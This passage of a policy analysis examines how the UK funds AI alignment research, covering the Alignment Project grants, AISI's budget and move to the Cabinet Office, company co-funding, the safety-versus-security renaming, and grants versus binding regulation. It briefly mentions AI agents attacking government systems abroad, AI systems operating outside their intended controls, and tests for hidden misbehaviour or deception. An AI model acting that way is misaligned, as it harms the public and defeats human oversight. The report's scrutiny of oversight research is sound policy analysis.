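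It is also unclear how much of the total is cash. At the launch, Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and the UK government did not say whether the £15 million included them. If the £27 million includes the full £5 million, the average grant falls to about £367,000 in cash. AISI can also offer credits for using companies' AI models, which would lower the cash figure further if they count towards the total.

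Cloud credits are still useful to teams that want to train or test large models, since these teams would have to spend much of a cash grant on computing anyway. *Future Proof* proposed a compute fund for this reason. But a mathematician who needs to hire two postdoctoral researchers for three years can't use credits to pay their salaries. The Alignment Project tried to meet these different needs by offering each team a different package.

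### The second round

When the government announced the first awards, it promised that a second round would open that summer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still gave this plan on its website in March. By August, however, AISI had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason in the notice, but the money may have run out. In February the £27 million was "available" for alignment research. According to the August notice, all of it had gone to first-round projects, so a second round would have needed new contributions. AISI's own planned budget also fell from £66 million to £60 million in April, and in July Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, whose online portal had handled the applications. Any of these could have contributed, as could the work of supervising 60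 new projects.

The change was awkward for researchers because many of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants had been told to expect another chance within months. A university team can't easily keep a postdoctoral researcher waiting for a competition that may not open. The promised academic grants could fill part of the gap, depending on their size and whether they cover alignment. Companies, which were eligible for the Alignment Project, may not be able to apply for them.

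### A new home and £120 million more

The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) transferred AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July. In September, ministers wrote in a letter that it was in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). AISI is therefore closer to the prime minister than before, but it no longer shares a department with the officials in charge of science policy, because responsibility for science went to the expanded business department.

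Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that on 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, set out the further £120 million for AISI as part of a package of around £600 million. Most of the package was for defence against biological, cyber and other threats involving AI. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that four days later the Budget added a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

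The extra £120 million equals half of AISI's planned budget for the four years to 2029/30. The Treasury did not specify in its announcement what period the money covers. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, its budget would triple to £180 million and then drop back.

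The Treasury also did not say whether any of the money was for external grants. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists its purposes as testing, research and technical standards. Research could include work at universities, but AISI's own scientists do all three. For cybersecurity, the same announcement allocates £25 million of the £60 million for a National Cyber Shield to a challenge fund for British AI and security innovators. It gives no equivalent figure for alignment researchers outside government.

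## Arguments over paying for safety research with public money

If ministers want to give researchers outside government a share of AISI's extra £120 million, they will need a reason for taxpayers, rather than AI companies, to pay.

### Why taxpayers and not companies?

Economists would call a good safety method a public good, because one company's use of it leaves no less for the others and, once it is published, nobody can easily keep it from a rival. Suppose a reliable test for hidden misbehaviour would cost £10 million to develop and be worth £4 million to each of five AI companies. It would be worth £20 million to them together, but any company that paid for it alone would lose £6 million, so each might wait for another to go first. The test would also protect people who have never bought anything from these companies, a benefit the companies have little reason to count. The government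 used a related argument when it founded AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues for publicly accountable research partly on the ground that companies' own safety work followed no common standard.

AI companies profit from the systems that create the risk, and they employ many of the people who know how to study it. They also have commercial reasons to do some of the work, since a company will lose customers if its agents delete their files. Public funding can therefore become a subsidy to these companies. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government reported that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release. This made the products safer for the public, but it also gave the companies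 expert testing funded by taxpayers.

A levy would keep the research under public control but shift the cost from taxpayers to AI companies. Britain introduced a gambling levy in April 2025, and UKRI receives a fifth of the proceeds for research on gambling harm. A 1 per cent levy on AI sales would need £6 billion of sales a year to replace AISI's planned £60 million a year. Ministers would also have to decide whether to charge the American developer of a model or the British firm that builds a product on it.

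The government could also make developers liable for the harm their systems do, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has asked it to explore along with licensing and registration. Liability gives a company a reason to pay for safety before anything goes wrong. It works less well for the extreme risks that worry CLTR, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

Nobody can say exactly how much companies underinvest, because they don't publish comparable safety budgets and much of their work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the product both safer and easier to sell. Charitable spending is easier to track. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through a single call for technical safety research, more than the whole £27 million Alignment Project.

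The largest public sums are for wider purposes than technical AI safety research. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) puts new money in the autumn Budget at £500 million, but that covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier AI. As part of this wider effort, HM Treasury expects up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million of public money. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so little of this funding is for research on making AI systems safe.

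### Small grants beside large laboratories

The average Alignment Project award of £450,000 would pay one researcher for about four years, if salary and overheads come to £110,000 a year. At that rate, all 60 projects together would fund about 240 researcher-years of work, which AISI's own technical staff would do in a little over two years. University teams can't train a frontier model, and they usually can't inspect the weights of the strongest commercial ones. They may find a problem in a small open model and be unable to tell whether it occurs in a large one.

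Although OpenAI has the models and the compute, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. A company with a product to release may be reluctant to pursue an idea that could take five years and fail, but a university mathematician can try it, and may not need a computer to do so.

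Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advises the Alignment Project, helped to invent a theory that suggests what such work might offer. In the 1980s she and her colleagues studied how a weak checker can test the claims of a much more powerful party that it doesn't trust. A common illustration uses a colour-blind person holding two balls. A friend insists that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the colour-blind person has good reason to believe that the colours differ, even without being able to see the difference.

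To help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, theorists would like to find questions that a system can answer consistently only if its claim is true. This research might cost no more than a few salaries. But a theorem about an ideal checker doesn't show that a busy person with a real language model will meet its conditions, and finding out may require frontier models that universities lack.

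Cavanaugh and Camilleri object to grant-making by AISI for a different reason. They do not want the institute to overstretch its technical staff, and they give "becoming a research funder" as an example of what it should avoid. Grant-making does take staff time, since each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams worked with a research sponsor. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to develop one or more "big bets" with ARIA, such as ways of identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. ARIA could then manage the awards while AISI advised on priorities.

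Funding even a good project achieves little if the work would have gone ahead anyway. AISI could test for this by following the 41 shortlisted teams that it turned down. If most of them did the same work with other money, the grants to the winners probably made little difference. If most dropped it, the case for the scheme would be stronger. The comparison would be imperfect because the panel presumably chose the better proposals, but it would give ministers much better evidence than applicants' own assurances. Commercial progress can also overtake a grant, as it did with ARIA's cancelled £18 million award.

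### Company money in a government scheme

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services all help to fund the Alignment Project, which studies the safety of products like theirs. A tobacco company that helped to fund a government programme on lung disease would face questions about its influence, even if every scientist was honest. The company could influence the research without suppressing any results if the programme favoured subjects the company was comfortable with, or if researchers softened their criticism in the hope of another grant.

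An independent panel assesses the proposals, but the funding partners may score them too, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have explained publicly how much those scores count or who makes the final choice. The outside advisers' role is also unclear. Computer Weekly describes the project as "led by" the advisory board, while AISI says on the scheme's website that the advisers guide its "direction and research focus". One adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. These ties make it more important to know who decides, although experts with no ties to the industry are scarce.

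The risk of bias depends on the subject. OpenAI would gain from a better general theory of alignment and has no obvious reason to skew research on it. It would have more to lose from a study showing that its safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, or that nobody can yet make a certain kind of agent safe. Publishing the partners' scores and reasons for rejection after each round would let outsiders see whether proposals for such studies fail more often. Companies could also pay into a common pool and give up any say in how AISI spends it.

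Turning down the companies' money would also have had drawbacks. The Alignment Project would have supported fewer teams, and the companies could have given the same sums directly to academics they chose, without a government panel.

AISI depends on companies more for access to their models than for grant money. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that access returned after 17 days. Losing OpenAI's contribution would shrink one grant scheme, but a lasting loss of access would end much of AISI's testing. AISI therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whether or not they fund its grants.

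Parliament is one check on such a relationship, but it has had trouble getting a response from AISI. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one in July.

### "Safety", "security" and present harms

AISI's change of name brought a dispute over what its money is for. The government said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, Computer Weekly reported. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told The Independent that a narrower approach risked leaving out a whole range of harms (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). For example, a hiring system that marks down women's applications harms people now, and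 they may never learn why they didn't get an interview.

The change could also narrow how researchers think about failure. Security usually implies an attacker, while safety also covers accidents and faulty design. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) draws this distinction when it warns of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". A programme that looked only for attackers might miss a medical system that gives wrong doses even though nobody has tampered with it.

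Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, defended the new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks AISI would study. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start" (quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). Ministers said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute* that bias and free speech had never been central to AISI and that the department dealt with them elsewhere.

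AISI's new remit covers crime, including present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as possible future catastrophes, but it excludes discrimination. Public money does fund research on discrimination elsewhere, for instance through UKRI's Responsible AI UK programme, but that programme doesn't have AISI's access to unreleased models.

People who would put severe risks first can point to the scale of the possible harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, and there may be few other funders working to prevent it. But nobody knows the probability to within even a factor of ten, and a funder can't work out from the size of a risk how much the next £1 million would reduce it. A modest grant that fixes a known flaw in hiring software might achieve more than another grant for a problem that nobody yet knows how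 to approach.

Some critics saw American influence behind the change. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents it as part of a move away from safety and towards Washington's new priorities, and cites the refusal of Britain and the United States to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that February. Britain wasn't copying the American name, because it renamed its institute about four months before the United States renamed its own, but ministers could already see what the new American administration wanted.

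AISI's grants since then only partly support the critics. The Alignment Project, which opened five months after the renaming, deals with AI systems that go wrong without any attacker, which is what "safety" meant before the name change. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that many experts took the possible loss of control over advanced AI seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The critics have a stronger case about social harms, since neither the Challenge Fund nor the Alignment Project took over the systemic scheme's focus on how AI affects society.

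### Research that speeds up adoption

Ministers like alignment research partly because they expect it to help AI spread. When the government announced the first Alignment Project awards, Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The government had already promised that the renamed AISI would drive AI's "uptake across the economy", in an announcement carried in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes similar hopes for that fund. The benefit is real, since a hospital that can check an AI system's advice may be able to use it to treat more patients.

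Safety research can increase the total number of serious AI failures if it leads companies to use AI more. Suppose a new method halves the chance of a serious failure each time someone uses an AI system, and companies respond by using the system three times as much. The number of serious failures then rises by half. The method reduces failures only if it cuts the risk per use by a larger factor than use grows.

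Safety research has helped AI spread before. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly because they wanted systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. Five years later the same approach helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. In a smaller example from the Alignment Project, the Stanford group that hopes to make training more predictable will also test a change that could make it faster. Any developer could use faster training to build more capable models, even without adopting the safety part of the work.

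Some safety research, such as a public record of AI incidents or a test for deception, gives developers little help in building stronger models, although a company might still advertise a good result. A funder worried about such side effects could ask applicants who else would use their findings and for what, and favour work whose main use is to detect danger. The funder would then turn down some useful research, including methods that make systems both safer and more capable.

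Narayan also assumes that the research will have favourable results. A project that found a popular system untrustworthy ought to reduce that system's use, at least until someone fixed it. If the government judges alignment grants by how much they increase adoption, such a project will look like a failure.

### Grants or binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urges the new prime minister to keep that promise. After the election the government agreed to consult on such a law and to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would mean setting out its role in an Act of Parliament (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). Ministers were less forthcoming by October 2025, when Baroness Lloyd was asked whether AISI would get binding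 regulatory functions. She described its research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked government systems abroad. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted Narayan as saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, which is different from a ban. A limit on training in Britain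 also does little about models that American companies train in the United States and sell to British users.

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, argued for putting expertise first. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone.

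His history also supports the other side. An Act of Parliament created the inspectorate and gave inspectors the power to enter a mill without the owner's permission. AISI has far more experts than the inspectorate had, but it has no equivalent power.

In Parliament, ministers sometimes answer questions about rules by pointing to research. When an MP asked how the government was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan began by citing AISI's expertise, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The MP replied that voluntary commitments were not enough. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a parliamentary committee raised the same doubt in a letter published by the UK Parliament. These exchanges show that funding can serve as an answer to calls for regulation, but not that Britain would have a law by now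 if it had spent less on research.

Several proposals combine regulation with publicly funded research. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends a law that could apply to foreign companies whose systems might cause substantial and foreseeable harm in Britain, while AISI continues its research at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours regulation alongside public investment in research and compute.

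Regulation and publicly funded research would each make the other more useful. A regulator can't sensibly demand proof that a model will stay under human control if nobody knows what would count as proof, and research might supply a test. A legal requirement to pass that test would give companies a reason to pay for improving it, which would reduce the underinvestment that justifies public grants.

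A law would also have made the 17 days without access harder for the companies to accept, though it might not have prevented the gap. If a British statute conflicted with a request from the White House, an American company could delay its release in Britain.

Andy Burnham has put more weight on an international agreement. On 30 November he called for "guardrails" that would include human control of AI and independent checks on developers, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The only bill the Prime Minister's Office named in the same announcement covers the cyber security of essential services and their suppliers, not how companies develop frontier models. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for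 the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) also favours using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, but warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Britain can fund research without either country, so ministers will still be able to point to their grants if the talks fail.
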